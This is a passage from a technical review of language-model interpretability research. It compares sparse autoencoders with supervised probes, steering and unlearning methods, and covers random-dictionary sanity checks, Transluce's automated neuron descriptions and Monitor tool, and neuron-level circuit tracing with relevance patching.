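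The DeepMind team had left open whether sparse probes fail because they pick up spurious patterns or because the features themselves are flawed. One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", bears on this question. The dictionary had a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. On its own, this feature scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, so its label was broader than what it actually detected.

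Spurious features played a smaller part. The researchers asked o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, much less than the probes had lost. This suggests that having a person read the labels and remove suspicious features, as in the SHIFT method that Marks favours, can't repair a dictionary whose sensible-looking features have gaps. The researchers tested only a handful of tasks, though, and call these results preliminary.

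### How an early advantage shrank

In October 2024, an Anthropic team reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on its own dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know why they couldn't reproduce this. When their probes used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic's probes had used each feature's highest activation in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a random sample of their tasks, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%.

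An experimenter who had stopped there would have had a respectable positive result. But the baselines were still reading one token, while the SAE probes were reading all of them. Anthropic had given its baseline the whole prompt too, by taking the maximum of each entry in the activation vector. That is a poor way to do it, since the entries of the residual stream have no special meaning of their own, and it worked badly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. They designed a better one, which computes

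s = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_r exp(x_r · q)

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t, and both sums run over all tokens. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe detects there. When the researchers let both the SAE probes and the baselines use either one token or all of them, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline. The researchers note that Gallifant and colleagues, who found an advantage for SAE probes on safety-related data in 2025, also used only single-token baselines.

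Kantamneni and colleagues found little sign that better SAEs would change the results. They tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka SAEs that the DeepMind team considered encouraging. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Marks's objection to the harmful-intent test also applies here. The researchers acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage in probing. Their results are good evidence that current SAEs don't make better classifiers across a wide range of tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether SAE features match what the model represents.

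### Steering and unlearning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a unit tracks a concept (probing) and whether changing the unit changes what the model does (steering). A feature that merely correlates with a concept should fail the steering test. The benchmark also includes prompting and fine-tuning for comparison.

They took their concepts from the text labels of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of four layers in two chat versions of Gemma 2. Every concept therefore came with an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. The methods that learn from labels received 144 training examples per concept. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written to include the concept, and half were the studied model's normal responses. The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, averages the activations over each half and subtracts:

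w = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

To steer the model, one adds a multiple of this vector, αw, to its activations while it generates text. To detect the concept, one computes h · w for each token and takes the maximum over the text.

For the steering test, the model answered general instructions that had nothing to do with the concept, and a language model judged the answers. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), for responding to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

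S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with two perfect ratings and a 1 scores 1.5, but an answer that ignores the instruction scores nothing, however fluently it discusses the concept. This matters because strong steering tends to damage a model's output. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured performance on the other half.

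Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, could compete with these two. It learns a single direction per concept, with a training objective that rewards both detection and steering. SAEs did worse than ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means on both tests. The detection test was demanding because it included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

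Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. Difference-in-means has no such help, so its lead over SAEs is more informative. It does need labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating one at under $0.00006, so all 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent. Not needing labels is therefore only a small advantage for SAEs when someone can describe the concept in words.

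The comparison's weak point is its labels, which Wu and colleagues took from Gemma Scope. These automatic labels describe what activates a feature rather than its effect on the output, so a low steering score could mean either that the feature is useless or that its label is wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They matched SAE features with the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, from cooking to physics. A feature matched a tag if it was active often enough on posts with the tag and rarely on others. They kept only features that seemed able to influence the model's output, and only tags with at least 50 posts, then took the 50 best remaining pairs. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. By their account, the original benchmark used one strength for all features.

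With these changes, the features from several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and had done well in *AxBench*. They still did worse than prompting. A hundred randomly chosen features with their original labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, which suggests that the improvement came from the new procedure rather than a difference in set-up. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so choosing good features helped even without relabelling.

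The comparison with LoRA somewhat favours the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting improved on the new concepts, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better, and LoRA might have improved too. The result shows that some dictionary features have the effect expected from their labels, which supports using SAEs to describe a model. It does not show that SAEs can replace supervision, because the selection required labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful as a research tool than in a product.

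Karvonen and colleagues compared steering methods for preventing a model from writing regular expressions in code when little labelled data was available. Switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives. Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both cite this experiment, which is the kind of narrow problem where the DeepMind team said SAEs succeed.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology from two small Gemma models. Editing a single biology-related feature could make a model fail some of the test questions with few side effects. Setting the feature to zero was not enough, so they gave it a negative value when it would normally be active. To cover more topics, they had to edit several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of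 an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the editing technique would need to improve before SAEs could compete.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Even if SAEs often lose on practical tasks, their defenders can point out that they reconstruct activations well and that people can interpret their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether good scores for reconstruction and interpretability are evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts.

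The paper starts with artificial data, for which the right answer is known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions f_i in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from a few of them:

x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i

Here b_i is 1 if concept i is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is a random strength. About 20 concepts were present at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, whereas nobody knows the right values for a real model. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest direction in the dictionary, which is 1 when the two are the same.

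In the easiest version, all concepts were equally common. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a popular variant that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, found only 3 of the 3,200 concepts at a similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. Yet the last three designs explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data.

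In the more realistic version, some concepts were more than 10,000 times as common as others. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Rare concepts contribute little to the average reconstruction error, so an SAE can miss them and still have a low error. This is a serious problem for safety researchers who hope that a dictionary will reveal a rare and dangerous behaviour.

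The artificial concepts were independent of each other, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated concepts, TopK again came closest to the true directions. TopK's success with equally common concepts shows that the data can contain enough information to recover them, so the other designs' failure in that case was not inevitable.

For real models, where nobody knows the true concepts, the researchers trained SAEs with one part fixed at or near random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting points. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points. A third version fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

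| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy of a one-feature probe | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score measures whether a single fact in the model can be changed without disturbing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language of Paris. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test.

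*Sanity Checks* concludes that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs. But its headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across designs, layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

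The dictionary that stays near its random start is also less random than it sounds. Suppose r is a feature's starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

In a space with 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to r. Training can therefore give d a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept, while a random direction would typically have a similarity near zero. The researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers that possible similarity to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and probing accuracy hardly changed, so d's freedom to move toward a concept doesn't explain the whole result.

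Readability was measured by how accurately a feature's label predicted when the feature would fire. Accuracy was 88% with the decoder kept near its random start, against 90% for the fully trained SAE. But the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was still free to learn. When the encoder was fixed instead, only about 30% of features scored above 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

The findings support the conclusion that good scores don't prove an SAE has found the right directions. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a rejection of SAEs. They did not test transcoders.

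Two other papers support this conclusion. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the features were about as easy to label as those from trained models. The paper's later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". A random transformer still receives real words as input, so a feature that fires on a particular word can have an accurate label even though the model has learned nothing. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and advises researchers to stop using two of its metrics, including one meant to measure how well an SAE helps to remove spurious correlations.

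### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Every task on which SAEs lost to supervised methods had a target named in advance. A dictionary can also suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, as the question-mark feature did for the DeepMind team.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for more cases of this kind and then checked whether they needed the SAE to find them. One dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE feature that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two unusually well, with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset.

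Their other case involved CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature appeared to detect bad grammar, but it often fired on sentences that the dataset labelled grammatical. The researchers read these sentences and found that many were ungrammatical. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted about 25% of the original labels. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences.

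The SAE kept a measurable advantage in this test. The researchers trained several classifiers on CoLA's original labels and tested them against the language models' votes. Overall accuracy was about the same, but on the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, the classifier using a single SAE feature did better than a probe on 128 features, which did much better than logistic regression. This is probably because the SAE learned the feature without the faulty labels, and a classifier with one feature has little capacity to fit them. The result comes from one dataset, and the votes are an imperfect standard.

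SAEs also have some practical advantages in this role. Websites such as Neuronpedia hold labels and examples for SAE features, so looking one up takes minutes. An SAE can also separate a difference between two datasets into several features, while a probe finds a single direction that may mix them. But the labels need checking. The best feature for detecting places in Italy scored 0.989, yet its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

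Christopher Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, disputes that SAEs allow open-ended discovery at all. The piece is opinion rather than a test. Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, wrote it as an informal commentary on his own song about the argument over SAEs. He points out that an SAE's dictionary has a fixed size and that nobody has shown that it reliably finds a model's most general or most common concepts. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks it too without changing the set-up and retraining the SAE. *Sanity Checks* illustrates this problem with artificial data, in which most SAE designs missed more than 90% of the concepts.

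Potts adds that retraining is expensive. He estimates that the computation for Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, and argues that thousands or even millions of small supervised models can be cheaper than one large SAE. The cost argument is weaker when many people use the same public collection of SAEs, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which supervised models to train.

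The evidence favours simpler methods for concepts that people can already name, although well-chosen SAE features can come close. SAEs are more promising for proposing unknown concepts, but these experiments support that use only weakly. Both of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases began with a labelled dataset, which made it possible to use a linear probe. To justify using SAEs for discovery without labels, researchers would need to show that they find things missed by other unsupervised methods, such as clustering, or by a language model that reads the texts and suggests patterns.

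## Transluce's descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

A catalogue of labelled neurons is another way to look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. Transluce, an independent non-profit laboratory, released one when it launched in October 2024. Its founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, wrote in their opening letter that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own models. They wanted outsiders to have tools that anyone can inspect, and AI systems to do most of the work researchers had been doing by hand.

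Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, and the team then used a sample of them to fine-tune a smaller explainer model, with 8 billion parameters, for the same task. Transluce published both the descriptions and the smaller explainer.

### How the pipeline works

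The method combines an explainer and a simulator, like OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The main changes made it practical to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best.

The pipeline starts by collecting exemplars, the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues drew them from about a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They cut the text into sequences of up to 95 tokens and presented the web passages to the model as if a user had typed them. They also divided the data into three equal parts, to write descriptions from one and test them on the others.

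A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Transluce collected separate exemplars for each sign and gave every neuron two descriptions. The two are often related. One neuron has its most negative activations on passages that mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive activations on passages with phrases like "east coast" and "eastern Sierra". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also describes the two signs separately when it labels the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, and shows the user the description that matches the activation's sign.

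The explainer model is then given 10 to 20 exemplars in which brackets mark the most active tokens. OpenAI had instead listed every token next to its activation value. Descriptions written from the bracketed text scored higher, perhaps because the numbers break up the passage and make it hard to read. The explainer's descriptions vary a lot in quality, so for the catalogue the team sampled 25 candidates for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, about 23 million in total.

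To choose among them, the pipeline runs the simulator on 25 passages that the explainer has not seen, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10. Twenty are those that activate the neuron most in the validation data, and five are random. If s_t is the predicted activation on token t and a_t is the real one, the candidate's score is the correlation

r = Σ_t (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √(Σ_t (s_t − s̄)² · Σ_t (a_t − ā)²)

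Here s̄ and ā are averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the 25 passages. A description that predicts the pattern of activations perfectly scores 1, and an unhelpful one scores about 0. The random passages penalize descriptions that are too broad, which lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

Prompting a large general-purpose model to simulate millions of descriptions would have been too slow and expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output the activations directly. A simulator should be trained on accurate descriptions, but the team needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. They therefore trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, used it to pick the best candidates for a new set of neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

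The team improved the explainer in a similar way. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini generated 50 candidate descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and the team then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring one directly. This fine-tuned model generated the catalogue. The published 8B explainer was trained on the catalogue's entries for 8,000 neurons and scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but the team could run GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service faster than it could run the 8B model on its own hardware.

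### One neuron from exemplars to label

Neuron 8,883 in layer 31, close to the model's output, shows why it helps to sample several descriptions. The exemplars for its positive activations have no topic in common. They include a shareholder notice in capital letters, a Russian text about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Choi and colleagues show five of the explainer's attempts, shortened in the table.

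| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |

The passages share a piece of spelling, which appears in "ABLE" in the notice, "NOTABUG" in the bug report and "stabilito" in the Italian sentence. The Russian word for "sets" has the same sounds in Cyrillic letters. The description about stability probably comes from words that contain "stab", but it leads the simulator to expect activity on words with a similar meaning and different spelling. Of the five descriptions, the pipeline keeps the one about word fragments. The other four would have been close to useless, and a single attempt could easily have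 produced one of them.

### Scores and cost

The human comparison began with four experts, who each described a few neurons. The one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a member of the research team, then described 100 randomly chosen neurons, covering only the positive or only the negative activations of each. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer, could check drafts against the simulator and revise them, and wrote about three versions per neuron.

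On test passages, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, which might have given their style an advantage, so the team repeated the comparison with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automatic description still scored higher for 65 neurons.

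The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, compared with three for the expert. The expert's work took 6 hours, so the result shows that the pipeline matches a person who spends three or four minutes on a neuron. At that speed, a person would need about 55,000 hours to describe both signs of every neuron.

Choi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary version, which would need about 150 attempts to match the score the fine-tuned one reaches with 50. For both models, the best score rises quickly over the first few attempts and then levels off. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made the descriptions worse, possibly because it made them less varied. Choi and colleagues did not compare neurons with SAE features, so these scores don't show whether neurons are harder to describe.

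For a typical description, the simulated activations have a correlation of 0.61 with the real ones, so they account for roughly 37% of the variation, on passages chosen mostly because the neuron is very active there. Average scores fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again. In some layers, the neurons form two separate groups, one with good descriptions and one with poor ones.

The choice of passages makes the scores hard to extend to ordinary text. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on a behaviour sometimes activated only moderately during it, and the descriptions may not cover that range. Their pilot experiments also showed that users steering a model need descriptions that exclude related contexts in which the neuron is inactive. Five random passages are a weak test of whether a description does this, because few of them will involve related contexts.

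The catalogue cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Three-quarters of this, $15,951, paid for GPT-4o-mini, which read about 51 billion tokens of exemplars and instructions and wrote about 600 million. The rest paid for 2,891 hours on A100 graphics processors to score the candidate descriptions with the simulator. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the exemplars and fine-tuning the models.

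### Monitor

Transluce built its neuron descriptions into Monitor, an interface for investigating why Llama gave a particular answer. The user enters a prompt and sees which neurons were active, with their descriptions. Because the descriptions are in ordinary language, the user can search for neurons by concept, then strengthen or suppress a group of related neurons and see how the answer changes.

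Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, explain how the interface ranks neurons by a normalized activation score and also sorts them into clusters, so that the user doesn't have to read a long list. To form the clusters, GPT-4o-mini shortens each description and another model turns the short version into a vector that represents its meaning. An algorithm then groups vectors that point in similar directions, and GPT-4o-mini gives each group a title.

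A user described a typical investigation in a comment under Transluce's letter. When asked how many rs are in "berry", Llama had answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which suggested that the model was reading "rs" as the abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed these neurons, Llama answered two. The user had been trying for some time to debug letter counting with an SAE, and first succeeded with Monitor.

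The same user found that this fix resembled the one for a better-known mistake, in which models judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Choi and colleagues report that Monitor helped trace known failures of this kind to previously unnoticed, irrelevant associations. They mention neurons labelled as Bible-related that were active on unrelated text. Such neurons could plausibly cause errors with decimals, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

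If suppressing neurons changes the answer, those neurons had some influence on it, but this doesn't confirm the explanation their labels suggest. Stronger evidence for the explanation about rupees would come from suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons, seeing the mistake persist, and repeating this with other words. The "berry" case is a single question with no such control.

Dasdan and colleagues used Monitor more systematically, on 54 moral questions, of which 31 were versions of the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save five). About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third in the list for trolley problems and ninth for the other moral questions. The titles of some of the most prominent clusters reflected a question's setting more than its moral issue.

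The researchers note that a neuron's rank does not measure its influence on the answer. They did not check the descriptions against their own prompts, and nobody scores the cluster titles against activations. The prominence of the setting could mean that it shapes the model's moral reasoning, or only that many neurons respond to individual words and have descriptions that reflect this.

### Descriptions of inputs and descriptions of outputs

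Like the Gemma Scope labels in *AxBench*, the catalogue's descriptions cover what activates a unit but not its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that responds to text about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, these observations suggest that the unit promotes the idea of war in a business setting, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A description based only on the input would omit the link to war, which matters for steering.

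They tried two ways of describing a unit by its output. One takes the direction v that the unit adds to the residual stream, which for a neuron is its column of W_down, and computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest entries of w therefore belong to the tokens that the unit promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The other method sets the unit to a high activation while the model reads a few random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. With both methods, GPT-4o-mini writes a description from the list of tokens. Both take far less computation than searching billions of tokens for exemplars.

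Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with Transluce's own, using 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation than the other five. Transluce's descriptions passed for 89.8% of neurons. Descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same exemplars, without Transluce's sampling and scoring, passed for 85.6%. Descriptions from the two output-based methods passed for 71.2% and 74%. This test is more lenient than Transluce's correlation score, since an uninformative description would pass about half the time.

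For the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen neurons and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the description. The output-based methods did better than Transluce's descriptions, but on units in MLP blocks the scores of all the methods reached only 45 to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy. They suggest that MLP units may be harder to steer because each MLP block changes the residual stream only gradually.

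Descriptions that combined both kinds of information generally did best on both tests. The exception was the input test on Llama's neurons, where Transluce's descriptions still scored slightly higher. This is expected, because Transluce's pipeline selects descriptions by how well they predict activations.

This is a serious objection to using the catalogue for steering, but not a reason to replace neurons with dictionary features, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same weakness in exemplar-based descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They also compared two descriptions of each of 100 SAE features in Gemma 2, one based on inputs and one on outputs. The two were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For the other 46, the output description either added another aspect of the feature or named a broader concept. The problem comes from how researchers label units,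 and they can correct it without choosing different units.

Choi and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their descriptions cover what a neuron represents, not how the model uses it. They hoped that other methods would build causal explanations on top of these descriptions. Transluce later did so itself in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes groups of neurons by the earlier tokens that activate them and the outputs they promote. *ADAG* reuses the 2024 explainer and simulator to describe the activating tokens.

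### Why Transluce chose neurons

Transluce's reasons for using neurons were mostly practical. Choi and colleagues found that good descriptions of neurons were already useful for understanding a model, and using neurons avoided the computation needed to train SAEs. They did not claim that neurons are the model's true concepts. Their pipeline works on any unit with a numerical activation, so they could have switched to SAE features later without starting again.

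Transluce also saw a possible advantage in the fact that one neuron can help represent several concepts, which leads others to avoid neurons. Such a neuron may be active because of one concept and push the model towards another. A neuron for Bible verses that fires on unrelated text might be an example. An SAE keeps only a few features active, so it may leave out weak interference of this kind. Someone who looks at the neurons directly could see the interference and trace an error back to it.

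This argument depends on the label being right. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" that fires on a decimal number might be misfiring, or it might respond to numbers with two parts and have a label that mentions only the most common kind. In the second case, nothing has gone wrong inside the model, and the supposed discovery is an artefact of the label. Choi and colleagues offer superposition only as a possible explanation.

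Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that a single description can't adequately describe a polysemantic neuron, and they name Transluce's method among those that rely on one. Their system has a language model write a deliberately inclusive account of a neuron's strongest exemplars, splits the account into separate conditions and groups conditions with similar meanings. Each group gets its own description, which the system revises over about five rounds, using a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activations. In the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they sampled, neurons had between 4.5 and 5.5 such groups on average, compared with about 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

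If these counts are even roughly right, one description per sign leaves out much of what many Llama neurons respond to. The exact numbers are less reliable, because they depend on how many possibilities the language model lists and how finely the system groups them. The revisions raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.1 in nearly every layer. But the system used the same groups before and after revising, so the improvement comes from better wording and doesn't measure the benefit of several descriptions.

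Transluce labels positive and negative activations separately, which helps when a neuron's unrelated meanings differ in sign. The published scores also help, because a neuron with several unrelated meanings should tend to have a low score, and users can be more suspicious of descriptions with low scores.

Monitor's clusters offer some further protection against wrong labels. If many neurons with labels about currency are active on the same prompt, it is less likely that all of them are responding to something else. This only works if the user knows how many such neurons are active on an ordinary prompt, because among 458,752 neurons a few with any given label will often be active by chance. The clusters can't correct a mistake that many labels share, because Monitor groups neurons by the wording of their descriptions, not by how they behave.

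Choi and colleagues suggested that future work compare neurons, SAE features and other units on specific tasks, such as debugging a model, to find out which is most useful for each task.

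## Transluce's circuits built from neurons

Researchers trace circuits to find out what a neuron does in a particular computation, which a description of what activates it doesn't explain. They estimate how much each unit contributed to one of the model's outputs, keep the units that contributed most and work out how these influenced each other. Researchers who wanted units as fine-grained as neurons usually chose dictionary features instead, because they believed that neurons were uninterpretable and that a behaviour would involve too many of them.

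Arora and colleagues tested the second part of this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which Transluce released in January 2026. The team revised it in June for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper reports that circuits of neurons can be as small and as accurate as circuits of SAE features if researchers change the usual method by reading the neurons before the MLP block mixes them together and using a better estimate of how much each neuron matters.

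### Faithfulness and completeness

The main test uses sentence beginnings from earlier work on SAE circuits by Marks and colleagues. In each one, the next word is a verb that has to agree with its subject. There are four patterns:

- "The parents" (followed by "are", not "is")
- "The athlete that the managers" ("like", not "likes")
- "The athlete that the managers like" ("does", not "do")
- "The secretaries near the cars" ("have", not "has")

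Each sentence beginning has a partner in which the missing verb's subject is plural instead of singular, or the reverse. For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. They worked with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training.

Their measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. These scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. To remove a unit, the researchers replaced its activation with its average over the dataset, so that it no longer carried information about the sentence at hand. They then computed

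Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average result for the intact model, and m(∅) is the result with all units removed. m(C) is the result when only the units in the circuit keep their real activations, and m(C̄) is the result when only the units outside the circuit keep theirs. Suppose the intact model favours the correct verb by 5, the model with all units removed by 1, and the circuit by 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9.

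A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. The second measure is necessary because two separate sets of neurons may do the same job, such as working out the right verb. A circuit that contains only one set can be perfectly faithful, but removing it will do little harm because the other set still works. Its completeness score will therefore be high, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

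To build a circuit, the researchers gave every unit an attribution score and kept the k highest-scoring units. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units. They then increased k to see how many units a good circuit needs.

The SAE features went through the same procedure. They came from Llama Scope, a public collection, in the version with eight times as many features as the activation vector has entries. As is standard for the benchmark, a circuit could include an SAE's reconstruction error as a separate unit if the error's attribution score was high enough. This can make SAE circuits more faithful, but an error term has no interpretation, so it leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

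### Taking activations before the down-projection

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier studies compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP block's output. Each neuron in the block contributes to nearly every entry, so a circuit made of output entries needs a great many of them to reproduce one neuron's effect. When the researchers used the neurons' activations instead, circuits of the same quality were about 100 times smaller.

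They attribute this to neurons forming a privileged basis, which output entries don't. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Neurons' scores vary more and include more extreme values, so the few highest account for more of the total effect. High-scoring neurons are also spread fairly evenly over the layers, whereas the highest-scoring output entries are concentrated in the last two.

Part of the apparent advantage of SAEs over neurons in circuit tracing therefore came from a poor baseline, as it had with the single-token probes that Kantamneni and colleagues examined. But with integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE features.

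### RelP and the half rule

The most direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to remove it and run the model again, but a model has too many neurons to test each one this way. Gradients are much faster to compute, since a single backward pass gives them for every unit. The gradient ∂m/∂v is the rate at which m changes when the activation v changes slightly. Because the model is nonlinear, the gradient at one point can be misleading about the effect of a large change.

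Integrated gradients deals with this by moving the activation in n steps from its value on the partner sentence x′ to its value on the original sentence x, and averaging the gradients along the way:

IG(v) ≈ Δv · (1/n) · Σ_i ∂m/∂v, computed at v = v(x′) + (i/n)Δv

where Δv = v(x) − v(x′). The researchers used ten steps, which takes ten backward passes. The result can still be noisy in a deep model.

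RelP, short for relevance patching, needs one backward pass:

RelP(v) = Δv · ∂m_R/∂v

The subscript R means that the gradient comes from a replacement model, a simplified version of the original that is valid only for the sentence in question. Jafari and colleagues published the method in 2025. Arora and colleagues had developed it independently at about the same time, and they were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. It works as follows:

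1. Run the original model on the sentence.
2. In each MLP block, SiLU multiplies the gate value g by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on g. Treat this factor as a constant, fixed at the value it had in step 1.
3. The model repeatedly divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. Treat the divisor as a constant too.
4. Each attention block computes how much information to take from each token. Fix these weights, so that only the information itself can vary.
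5. Compute the gradient, dividing it by two wherever it passes through the product of two varying numbers in an MLP block.

The last step is the half rule. Once the SiLU factor is a constant s, a neuron's activation is a = s · g · u, where g and u both depend linearly on the block's input x. If x doubles, g and u both double and the activation quadruples. Multiplying the input by the gradient, which should divide the activation among the parts of the input, then gives

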